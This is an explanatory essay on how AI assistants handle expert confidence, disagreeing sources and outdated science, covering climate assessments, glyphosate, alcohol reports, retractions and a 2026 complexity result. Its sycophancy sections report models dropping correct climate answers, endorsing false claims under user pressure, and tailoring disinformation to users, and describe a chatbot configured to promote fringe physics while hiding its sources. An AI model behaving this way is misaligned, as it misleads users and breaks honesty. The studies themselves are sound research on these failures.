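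The researchers conclude that extended reasoning consistently impairs calibration (the match between a model's confidence and the experts'), but their evidence comes from one 2025 model. Its worst result on the IPCC sentences was 18 fewer correct answers out of 300 than with no reasoning, which may partly be chance, and the longest reasoning did no worse than none. The growing overconfidence is harder to dismiss because it appeared on both tests. This is at least a good reason not to assume that longer reasoning gives a model a better idea of what experts think.

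### What the search result measures

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48.7 to 89.3 per cent. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models mostly lack access to the right evidence, rather than the ability to reason about it. But the IPCC's reports are free online, with the confidence label printed in brackets after the sentence. The researchers didn't check whether the search had found the sentence with its label. If it had, the 89.3 per cent measures how well the model can look up a label.

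When a panel has rated a claim, an assistant should look up the rating. The score is little evidence of how well a model would judge claims that no panel has rated, since it would have to work from the research. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged claims badly from research in the tests on biology databases described earlier, when it read only a few abstracts.

A cleaner test would block the IPCC's own pages from the search, or use sentences from the next report before the IPCC publishes it. The second option would also keep models from recalling the answers from training. Most of them had probably seen the Sixth Assessment, which may have raised even their scores without search.

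### Weighing experiments without a label to find

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests models on biology hypotheses without letting them look up the answer. The 96,000 hypotheses were built from published data, and a typical one is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the result that decides the question, and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true.

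They scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of

(p − θ)²

where p is the model's probability and θ is 1 if the data support the hypothesis and 0 if they don't. Lower is better. Saying 80 per cent costs 0.04 if the hypothesis is true and 0.64 if it is false. Exactly half of the hypotheses were true, so a forecaster who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would rate the true one higher about three times in four. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, mainly because the probabilities they gave were too low.

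The researchers' choice of an even split makes the models look worse than they are. Most drugs leave most genes unaffected, so it is reasonable for a model to start out doubtful. But when the researchers told the models to start from 50 per cent, calibration improved only modestly and the ranking got worse, so the unusual split can't be the whole explanation. The models also tended to change their estimates by more than each new result justified.

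Training helped a lot. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3, an open model, on the task. The best scored 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82 per cent of the time. When they left one of the three areas of biology out of the training and tested on it, the model's probabilities were still on about the right scale, but its ability to rank the hypotheses didn't carry over. A model can apparently learn in general what "70 per cent" should mean, but it needs knowledge of the field to tell strong evidence from weak.

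The models overstated the certainty of the IPCC sentences and understated that of the biology hypotheses. A developer who told an assistant to hedge more because of the first error would make the second worse.

### When the user disagrees

So far the models only had to answer a question, but real users argue back. Language models tend to shift their answers toward what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers train models on the answers people prefer, and people often prefer agreement.

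In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment. This report to Congress rates its findings much as the IPCC does, and the models had to pick the confidence level for each claim. The user either stayed neutral, said they believed the rating should be different, asked whether the model was sure, or cited researchers who disagreed. In the last three cases, the user argued for the far end of the scale, such as "low" for a claim rated "high".

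Mistral-7B matched the assessment on 52.9 per cent of the claims when the user was neutral, but on only 4.3 per cent when the user cited other researchers. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell only from 31.8 to 28.3 per cent when the user cited researchers, but it fell to 14.7 per cent when the user asked whether the model was sure.

The neutral scores are less impressive than they look. The assessment rates 53.9 per cent of the claims "high", so a model could beat Mistral-7B by answering "high" every time. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, seems to have nearly always answered "high". It scored 54.2 per cent both with a neutral user and with one who pressed it by citing researchers, probably because its answers depended on neither the user nor the claim.

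The drops may also be somewhat exaggerated. The users in the prompts disagreed and told the model to "rate it accordingly", so a model that answered "low" may have been following an instruction. It couldn't object, because it could reply only with a letter.

Koneru and colleagues then added parts of the assessment to the prompt, to see whether having the evidence at hand would protect the models. These are the scores when the user cited other researchers:

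| Model | Claim only | With the evidence | And the research gaps | And the assessors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

The recovery in the last column is weaker than it seems, because the text added there explains how confident the assessors were in the same standard terms that the model has to choose from. Even with the answer more or less supplied, Mistral-7B got 41 per cent of the claims wrong.

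Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B did worse when given a summary of the evidence, and worse still with a list of research gaps. An honest account of what scientists don't know may make these models more likely to agree with a doubtful user. An assistant that retrieves a section on uncertainties should therefore also retrieve the experts' overall rating, which already takes those uncertainties into account.

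All 19 models are small by current standards, and within this range the larger ones weren't reliably safer. When the user cited researchers and the prompt contained only the claim, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B both scored zero, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 36 per cent. With the full text in the prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored 66.5 per cent.

### The UNESCO and University College London study

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a larger study, which tested up to 33 leading models, at the COP31 climate conference in Turkey. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), which carries the UN's own news story, the best models answered 88 to 96 per cent of textbook-style climate questions correctly. Even the strongest scored only 71 to 77 per cent when judging whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim.

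Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, adds that climate scientists judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work. On these figures, the models are worse at weighing a new study, but a user who reads such an explanation could easily assume they are equally good at both.

The researchers asked the models 656 questions about climate policies and checked the answers against En-ROADS, a simulator of energy and climate policy. The models did worst on how policies work together, getting 33.8 per cent right when guessing would get 33.3 per cent (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). Answering such questions requires a calculation rather than knowledge of what scientists agree on, so an assistant would do better to run the simulator.

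To test for sycophancy, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with made-up evidence. All 15 models abandoned some of their correct answers, and some endorsed false statements, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

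About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, before the user had offered any evidence. If accuracy fell by about a third in total, then roughly a quarter of the correct answers, not eight in ten, changed at the first objection. That is still far too many for questions with well-established answers. Kitson mistakenly reports the figure as eight out of ten models changing their answers.

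This test challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score. Such a model would be no use to a user who had spotted a real mistake. A better test would also have users object to wrong answers, and reward the model for correcting them when the objection is sound. An assistant can ask what an objection is based on. If the user names a study, the assistant can search for it and read it, which would also catch much of the made-up evidence.

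Accuracy also depended on the language. In tests of five models in 13 languages, the average was 88.6 per cent in English and about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese. Global Issues gives lower averages for Hindi and Bengali (both 83.6 per cent), Urdu (81.4) and Swahili (78.3). The models therefore gave almost twice as many wrong answers in Swahili as in English. The science doesn't change with the language, so an assistant could search the English literature before answering in Swahili, but it would still have to translate the level of certainty correctly.

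### Do chatbots spread mainstream science?

In *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025) argues that training and retrieval push chatbots toward the scientific mainstream. Answers that are common and consistent in the training text become the most probable. Further training then narrows the possible replies to one that people find good, and retrieval pulls that reply toward what the sources support. A search engine lets users pick a page they already agree with, whereas a chatbot gives them a single answer. Hausfather is cautiously hopeful that this will bring expert views to more people.

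His evidence is this account of training and what he has seen on X, where users ask the chatbot Grok to settle arguments. Grok's developer, xAI, has tried to steer it ideologically, but he finds it surprisingly accurate on climate change, vaccines and evolution. He didn't test this systematically. He also says that the "consensus" inside a model is whatever the data and training have made most likely, not a vote of experts.

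A month later, The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reported on a test by the campaign group Global Witness, in which researchers posed as users with different beliefs. Grok gave false climate information that fitted the beliefs of a user who seemed to distrust science, and ChatGPT's answers also varied with the user. Global Witness published its findings in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025). So Hausfather may be right about how Grok answers in public threads, but Grok may answer differently when a user has told it a lot about their views.

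The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, is much more pessimistic. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that a large part of a scientist's expertise is knowing what not to read. Physicists learn which papers to ignore through years of talking to each other, and they reject fringe work without much deliberation. A language model has only the text, and a fringe paper can look just like a normal one.

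To demonstrate the danger, they set up two customised versions of ChatGPT 5.1, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but can't yet derive from theory. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website that hosts alternative physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Two experts marked the answers out of ten. The standard ChatGPT got between 6 and 10, averaging 7.9, and the customised versions got about 0 to 2. When asked whether an exact formula gives the fine-structure constant, the standard version correctly answered that no valid one exists, while the customised version offered several that used numbers such as π and the golden ratio.

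This shows that someone can make a chatbot that presents fringe physics fluently in a few days, without retraining the model. The non-physicists on the team couldn't tell that the answers were wrong. But it doesn't show that a model can't recognise fringe work, because this one was instructed not to try. On the same questions, the standard version mostly gave the mainstream answer. Collins and colleagues expect this because mainstream views dominate technical material on the internet, and Hausfather agrees with them on this point.

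In another test, which bears more directly on judgment, they asked several models to write up an invented discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Only one or two of the models pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none mentioned that LIGO couldn't have detected such a pair. A physicist in the field would probably have objected at once. But the prompt asked for a paper rather than an opinion, so the models may again have failed partly because they were following instructions. Collins's argument is most convincing in cases like this one, where nobody has written about the subject and the models have no mainstream answer to repeat.

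Researchers could test whether models lack this judgment by mixing fringe papers with ordinary ones, removing author names and websites, and asking models and physicists to sort them. If the models did badly, an assistant would have to rely on where a paper appeared and who cites it, much as a layperson does. Users can also check sources, but only if the assistant names them. Collins and colleagues told their customised versions not to give references that would lead back to viXra, so users have good reason to be suspicious of a chatbot that makes a surprising scientific claim and won't give its source.

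## What should an AI do when good sources disagree?

Two careful official reports may contradict each other because they addressed different questions. In that case, the conflict often shrinks or disappears once an assistant compares the reports' questions and evidence. Without that comparison, siding with the more famous body or telling the user that scientists are divided could be a mistake.

### Glyphosate, hazard and risk

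Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer.

People often explain this conflict by the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that could cause damage "in some circumstance, at some level of exposure", as Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's group, told NPR (Alabama Public Radio, 2015). Risk is how likely the hazard is to cause harm at the doses people actually get.

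This distinction resolves one apparent conflict. In 2016 a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer. As *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) explains, the panel's task covered only the traces left in food. The panel could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice. The panel and IARC could both be right if glyphosate endangers people who spray it for decades but not people who eat traces of it in food.

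The distinction between hazard and risk does not resolve the conflict between IARC and EFSA over glyphosate. EFSA's news release, *Glyphosate*, called the weedkiller "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard", so EFSA was judging the hazard too. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017), who took part in the European assessment, describe it in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. They note that a hazard is a property of the substance itself, so different assessments should agree about it. An assistant that told a user "IARC measures hazard and EFSA measures risk" would be explaining away a real disagreement.

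### Different products and different studies

EFSA's fact sheet for the public, *Glyphosate* (2015), gives another explanation. IARC assessed both pure glyphosate and commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals, while EFSA assessed only glyphosate. Some studies suggest that certain commercial products damage DNA, while studies of glyphosate alone do not show this.

IARC rejects this explanation. It found "sufficient" evidence of cancer in animals given pure glyphosate, and "strong" evidence of DNA damage from both pure glyphosate and the products that contain it. The distinction between the chemical and the products matters more in studies of people, because farmers spray the products and the effects of their ingredients are hard to separate.

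The two bodies also considered different studies. IARC uses only data that outsiders can examine, while EFSA also reads the full reports that companies submit to regulators. IARC's animal evidence came from seven long-term studies, and the European assessment added five more. IARC's rule makes its reasoning easier to check but left it with less data. Both relied mainly on industry-sponsored animal experiments, because hardly anyone else had run them.

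The extra studies can't explain the whole conflict either, since the two bodies also disagreed about studies they had both seen.

### Four mice

One of these was an experiment from 1993 on male mice. The tumours in question are haemangiosarcomas, cancers of the blood vessels.

| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Mice with the tumour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 50 |
| 100 | 0 of 50 |
| 300 | 0 of 50 |
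| 1,000 | 4 of 50 |

IARC relied on a trend test, which uses all four groups to ask whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. If the four tumours had occurred at random among the 200 mice, the chance of finding all of them in the top-dose group would be

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.4%

The European reviewers also compared each dose with the untreated mice. If only the top-dose group and the untreated group count, the same calculation gives

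(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) = 5.9%

That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. (Both calculations are simplified because they ignore when each mouse died.) The trend test makes better use of the data when a tumour is rare, so IARC had good reason to take the result seriously.

But Tarazona and colleagues also list similar experiments. In one, the top-dose group received nearly five times as much glyphosate, and none of its 49 mice had the tumour. In another, 2 of 51 untreated mice had it, compared with 1 of 51 at the highest dose. Researchers also check many kinds of tumour, in both sexes and in several experiments. With 100 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one result with a probability of 0.4 per cent or less could be as high as 30 per cent.

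The European reviewers discounted some other tumours because they appeared only at doses above 4,000 mg/kg, which made the mice ill. That objection doesn't apply to the 1993 experiment, where the reviewers found no harmful effects at 1,000 mg/kg apart from the disputed tumours. The remaining disagreement is about how much one striking trend should count when similar experiments don't reproduce it. This disagreement matters less for food, since 1,000 mg/kg is 2,000 times the daily intake that EFSA considered acceptable in 2015.

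### Farm workers and the newer reviews

The human evidence has a similar problem. In several studies, researchers asked people with and without non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, about their past pesticide use. Most of these studies found some link with glyphosate, but people who are ill may remember their exposure differently. The Agricultural Health Study avoided this by recording pesticide use first and following the users for years. It found no link. IARC objected in 2015 that the follow-up was too short for many cancers to appear, but an update published in 2018, with more than 54,000 participants, still found no link.

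A 2019 meta-analysis found a 41 per cent higher rate of the lymphoma in the most heavily exposed groups. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) questioned the decision to focus on those groups. Luoping Zhang, who led the analysis, replied that if a chemical causes cancer, the people with the most exposure should be the most likely to get it. Her reasoning is sound, but the update of the Agricultural Health Study found no sign that risk rose with heavier exposure.

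In September 2026 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency considered a large 2025 study that had reported more tumours in rats given glyphosate, even at doses that European regulators consider safe. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the committee kept its view that glyphosate should not be classified as a carcinogen.

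Two months later the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) posted three draft papers, and writers immediately drew opposite conclusions from them. *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) emphasised the "positive association" between glyphosate products and blood cancers, while *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) emphasised the caveat that chance "cannot be reasonably ruled out".

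Both quotations are accurate. Together they nearly match IARC's definition of "limited" evidence in humans, which is a credible association that chance, bias or some other factor might still explain. NIEHS's conclusion about the human studies is therefore close to IARC's in 2015, but NIEHS gave no formal rating. According to its *Protocol Development*, the team planned to rate the strength of the evidence but dropped that step. An assistant shouldn't tell a user that the US government has now either classified glyphosate as a carcinogen or cleared it.

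### Two American reports on alcohol

Two expert groups published reports on alcohol within a month of each other, and the reports seemed to give opposite advice. CBS News reported that both were meant to inform the same update of the US dietary guidelines. One was the National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025), first released in December 2024. The other was a government-commissioned draft by Shield, Keyes and colleagues (2025), *Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study for Public Comment*.

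| | National Academies | Intake study |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Death from any cause | Death from conditions that alcohol can cause |
| Method | Pool studies that compared the death rates of drinkers and others | Apply the risks for each disease to US death statistics |
| Compared with | People who never drank | People who never drank |
| Main result | Moderate drinkers had a 16% lower risk of death | Above 7 drinks a week, at least a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying from alcohol |

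Many earlier studies produced misleading results because of the group they compared drinkers with. Suppose moderate drinking makes no difference, and 10 per cent of both never-drinkers and moderate drinkers die during a study. Suppose also that 20 per cent of former drinkers die, because many of them gave up drinking when they became ill. If the researchers combine equal numbers of never-drinkers and former drinkers as "non-drinkers", 15 per cent of that group will die, and moderate drinkers will seem to have a third less risk. Both American reports avoided this mistake, so it can't explain why they differ.

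Differences in outcome and method explain more of the disagreement. For example, 100 of every 1,000 never-drinkers might die over some period, compared with 84 of every 1,000 moderate drinkers. Moderate drinkers may also be richer or have better medical care. If those advantages alone would have reduced their deaths to 83, then alcohol caused one extra death per 1,000 people, and both reports could be right. The National Academies committee wrote only that moderate drinking "is associated with" lower mortality, and gave that conclusion moderate certainty.

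The remaining disagreement is about whether alcohol itself prevents some deaths. Shield and colleagues cite studies of gene variants that affect how much people drink. People inherit these variants more or less by chance, so the variants should be less closely linked to wealth and health than drinking habits are. The studies found no protection against heart disease, strokes caused by blocked arteries, or diabetes at low levels of drinking. But these studies depend on their own assumptions, and the intake study's calculations didn't include them.

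The sources disagree most about men who have two drinks a day, an amount the National Academies committee counted as moderate. The committee found that people at the higher and lower ends of moderate drinking had similar death rates. The final intake study, published in June 2026, estimated the risk of premature death from alcohol at 1 in 25 for people who have two drinks a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

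The rise from 1 in 1,000 also looks more sudden than it is. Drug Policy Facts' *Moderate Alcohol Consumption Associated With Increased Risk Of Mortality And Morbidity* gives the risk as 1 in 1,000 above 7 drinks a week and 1 in 100 above 8.5. Those figures and the 1 in 25 at 14 drinks lie close to a straight line, with each extra weekly drink adding five or six deaths per 1,000 people. The risk increases tenfold between 7 and 8.5 drinks mostly because it starts so low.

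The two reports agree on some questions. Both link even moderate drinking to a higher risk of breast cancer, and the National Academies committee put the increase at 10 per cent. Lowry (2024) points out in *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* that the committee gave no dietary advice, so an assistant shouldn't cite its report as recommending a daily glass of wine.

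### Weak evidence and firm recommendations

Sources can also disagree about what to do even when they agree about the evidence. Some adolescents whose gender identity differs from their sex ask for drugs that suspend puberty, or for testosterone or oestrogen. In 2020 England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reviewed the evidence on both treatments and rated its certainty as very low. In 2024 the Cass Review, an independent review for England's health service, also found the evidence weak. Yet several medical societies support offering these treatments to adolescents after careful assessment.

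The Endocrine Society, which represents hormone specialists, rated the evidence as low quality in its 2017 guideline. It still "suggested" puberty blockers, a weak recommendation, and "recommended" hormones for adolescents who met its conditions, a strong one.

A certainty rating describes how much one can trust an estimate of a treatment's effects. A recommendation also depends on how bad the possible harms are, what happens without treatment and what patients care about. GRADE, the rating system used in medicine, discourages strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence but allows exceptions, for example when a patient is likely to die without treatment, as with a life-threatening bleed in the brain.

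Supporters of treatment argue that waiting also has lasting effects, because puberty changes the body in ways that are hard to reverse. They point to patients' distress, clinical experience and studies in which patients improved. They add that a blinded trial of puberty blockers is nearly impossible, since patients would soon notice whether puberty was continuing. They also argue that doctors use many other treatments for children on similarly weak evidence.

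Critics reply that many of the studies were small or short, or had no adequate comparison group, so the patients might have improved anyway or because of psychotherapy. The treatments can affect fertility and bone density, and some effects of hormones are permanent. Critics also doubt that adolescents can fully weigh these consequences. The Cass Review did not find good evidence that hormones reduce deaths by suicide, which weakens the case for treating this as one of GRADE's life-or-death exceptions.

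Low certainty doesn't prove either side right. Sweden's health authorities also acted on weak evidence when they decided in 2022 to restrict the treatments to exceptional cases outside research. Gordon Guyatt, who helped create GRADE, co-wrote reviews that rated most of the evidence on these treatments as low or very low certainty. In 2025 he and his colleagues publicly objected to people using those reviews to justify bans.

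An assistant shouldn't infer from medical societies' recommendations that the treatments work, or from the low certainty of the evidence that they don't. Whether they improve mental health is a factual question that better studies could help answer. How to weigh an unwanted puberty against a treatment that a patient might later regret is partly a question of values. Official positions have been changing, so the assistant should give the country and date of any guideline it cites.

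### When several reviews are one body of evidence

If three reviews agree and one disagrees, it is tempting to go with the three. But they may have pooled the same studies, in which case their agreement is like that of experts who all learned from the same teacher. In 2014 Dawid Pieper and colleagues proposed a measure of this overlap called the corrected covered area:

CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r)

Here c is the number of reviews and r is the number of distinct studies. N is the total number of inclusions, so a study that appears in three reviews counts three times. The fraction divides the number of repeat inclusions by the number there would be if every review included every study.

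Suppose three reviews each include 15 studies. That makes 45 inclusions, but there are only 20 distinct studies. The overlap is

(45 − 20) / (20 × 3 − 20) = 25 / 40 = 62.5%

Anything above 15 per cent counts as very high on the usual scale. An assistant that described the three reviews as "45 studies" would make the evidence seem more than twice as large as it is.

Thorough reviews of the same question should find the same studies, so overlap isn't a fault. Agreement between overlapping reviews shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on one team's judgment, but it adds little new data. The measure of overlap treats all studies equally, so two reviews can have a low overlap and still depend on the same very large trial.

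The overlap is just as useful when reviews disagree. If it is low, the assistant should look at the studies that only one review included. If it is high, the reviewers probably interpreted the same data differently. IARC included 7 animal experiments on glyphosate, and the European assessment included those and 5 others, so the overlap is (19 − 12) / (24 − 12), or 58 per cent. The assistant should therefore look closely at how each body interpreted the shared experiments, such as the one with the four mice.

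### Checks, in order

The assistant can work through these checks until it finds why the sources disagree. The early checks are the quickest and often make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Are the sources about the same claim, population and dose?** "Can glyphosate cause cancer?" and "Does glyphosate in bread cause cancer?" are different claims. "Moderate drinking" can mean one drink a day or two.
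2. **Did they use the same evidence?** Compare the lists of studies, calculate the overlap and find out why each source left out what the other included.
3. **Do they date from the same time?** IARC's objection to the short follow-up of farm workers came before the 2018 update. Compare the dates of the literature searches as well as the dates of publication.
4. **Did they apply the same standard of proof?** One body may flag a credible suspicion, while another requires consistent results before it classifies a substance. Both could then describe the evidence accurately and still give it different labels.
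5. **Do they differ about values?** If they agree on the likely benefits and harms but recommend different things, more data may not bring them together.

### Reporting what is left

If the sources still conflict after these checks, the assistant should say exactly what they disagree about, not just that experts are divided. On glyphosate, for example, it could say, "IARC thinks glyphosate can probably cause cancer, and European regulators think it probably can't. They disagree mainly about inconsistent results in animals and farm workers. Most regulators don't think the traces in food are a cancer risk. If you spray it often, it makes sense to limit your exposure."

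The assistant can say which argument it finds stronger and why, as long as it makes clear that this is its own judgment and not the consensus. It shouldn't average the two positions or assume that each has a 50 per cent chance of being right. It should also say what evidence might settle the question. For alcohol, that could be a long randomised trial of moderate drinking, though it would be difficult to run. Where the disagreement is about values, the assistant can explain what each choice would put at risk and let the user weigh those risks.

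## What should an AI do when its sources are out of date?

Sources can all agree and still be wrong because scientists have learned something since they were published. A new finding usually passes through four stages, each adding to the delay, before it changes what an assistant says. Reviewers include it in a review, an assessment body cites the review in a report, a developer trains a model on text that includes the report, and eventually a user asks a question.

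| Delay | Typical length | Can web search remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research to review | A year or two from the reviewers' last search to publication, plus the wait for someone to start | No |
| Review to assessment report | Up to five to seven years for the IPCC | No |
| Report to training text | Months or more, depending on when the developer next trains a model | Yes |
| Training to question | Several months until release, then as long as people use the model | Yes |

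The physical science volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment came out in August 2021 and could use only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January that year. An assistant that quotes it in December 2026 leaves out almost six years of research. In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) expect the current assessment cycle to end in 2029 or 2030.

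An IPCC report may leave out even a paper that was published in time to be included. The IPCC cited about 60 per cent of the climate studies in a major database in its first assessment but only around 15 per cent in its sixth, according to Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*. The IPCC may be choosing better papers, but nobody can read everything, so a study's absence from a report doesn't mean the IPCC rejected it.

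The last two delays are shorter. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with training text that ended in October 2023, so the model was seven months behind at release. Suppose a journal accepted a climate paper in February 2021, just too late for the IPCC to consider. If the next volume comes out in 2028 and a model trained on it follows in mid-2029, users without web search will first get the IPCC's view of that paper more than eight years after its acceptance. A model may have been trained on the paper itself much sooner, but only as one document among millions.

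### How soon reviews need updating

Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 good reviews of drugs, devices and procedures. They looked for signs that a review needed updating, such as a result gaining or losing statistical significance, an effect changing by at least half, or news of a serious harm. Half the reviews had such a sign within 5.5 years of publication, and 23 per cent had one within two years. For 7 per cent, the sign had appeared before publication.

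If we count from the reviewers' last search instead, 4 per cent of the reviews had a sign within one year and 11 per cent within two. The 7 per cent falls between these figures, which suggests that reviews typically came out one to two years after the search.

A median of 5.5 years before a review needs updating means a chance of about 12 per cent per year. If that rate stayed constant, a ten-year-old review would have about a 70 per cent chance of needing an update. The rate was much higher for heart and circulation topics, and for reviews whose original studies had conflicting results. These reviews date from 1995 to 2005, so the figures are only a rough guide to how hard an assistant should look for newer trials. They don't show that 70 per cent of ten-year-old reviews reach the wrong conclusion, because an effect can shrink by half and still be worthwhile.

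### Can models keep up by learning new papers?

Developers can update a model by training it further or putting new papers in its prompt. *ScienceMeter* (2025) compared five such methods on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 32B. For each topic, the researchers chose one paper from before the model's training cutoff, a later one that cited it, and an even later one to represent future research. GPT-4o wrote a true claim and a false claim about each paper.

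In computer science, the best method for keeping old knowledge preserved 85.9 per cent of it. The best method for learning new claims taught the models 71.7 per cent of them, and the best method for anticipating future papers scored 37.7 per cent. No method was best at all three. When the models had to write a claim themselves, they became confidently wrong about three times as often as they became unsure.

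Putting the new abstract in the prompt worked well for the larger model when it only had to judge claims. The model kept 99.1 per cent of its old knowledge, compared with about 89 per cent after further training. But the researchers gave it the right abstract, so it didn't have to find one.

Both models are weak by current standards. Most of the test's questions are also about what a named paper found, which would limit the test even with better models. A model could learn the findings of every new paper and still be unable to tell whether scientists in the field had changed their minds.

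### Retracted papers

A retraction is easy to miss because old copies of the paper carry no warning. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess 217 well-known papers that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems. They asked about each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also asked whether each of 61 claims from these papers was true, and about two thirds of the answers were positive.

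Web search doesn't automatically solve this. The same year, *MIT Technology Review* asked four AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of them mentioned the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data, and in a second test it cited only five.

An AI can check every paper for retractions before citing it, using the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref, the organization that registers identifiers for journal articles, has offered free since 2023. This won't catch a bad paper that no journal has retracted yet. *The Lancet* took twelve years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, although other researchers had refuted it long before.

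### When an official position trails the specialists

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on social media. It said the virus spread mainly through droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. There was already evidence against this. At a choir practice in Washington State on 10 March, one singer had symptoms, and 52 of the other 60 people later fell ill. Many of them had not been close to that singer.

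In July 2020, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, who study airborne particles and infection, asked health authorities in an open letter to recognise that the virus could spread through the air indoors. Their letter had the support of 239 scientists. The WHO then said it couldn't rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It described such spread more plainly in April 2021, and used the word "airborne" on its public information page in December 2021, almost 21 months after the original post.

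Part of the dispute was about language. Infection-control doctors tended to reserve "airborne" for diseases such as measles, which can infect people across a building. They also commonly assumed that particles larger than 5 micrometres soon fall to the ground. Aerosol scientists knew that much larger particles can float long enough to cross a room. The WHO also had practical reasons for caution, since calling the disease airborne would have implied that hospitals needed respirators they couldn't get.

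The letter didn't show what share of specialists agreed with it, but its signatories included leading experts on how particles move through air and gave reasons that others could check. In August 2020 an assistant could have given the WHO's position and its date, explained that many aerosol scientists disagreed, and suggested opening a window. An assistant that treated the WHO's page as the consensus would have repeated the mistake until the WHO corrected it.

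### Two conjectures that fell in 2026

In the WHO's case, the evidence built up over months. In mathematics, a single proof can make every older source wrong overnight.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes one such case. The problem known as 3-SAT gives you a list of yes/no variables and a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". You have to find out whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that no shortcut could do fundamentally better. For some fixed c above zero, every algorithm would need a time of at least

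2^(cn)

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that this is false. Its algorithm runs in a time of roughly

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

where K is a constant. This exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually drops below cn however small c is. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis too. Both companies checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, and two other computer scientists soon posted simpler proofs.

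A proof checked in Lean establishes exactly the statement that someone typed in, so a person still has to check that the statement expresses the intended result. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider reports that it does, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large, so the result won't speed up any real calculation.

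An assistant also has to update whatever depended on the old belief. Researchers had shown that many other problems, such as finding large groups of mutual friends in a network, must be hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Those arguments no longer work, but the problems may still be hard. The assistant should stop citing the hypothesis as a reason to call them hard, but it shouldn't start calling them easy. P versus NP, the most famous question in the field, remains open.

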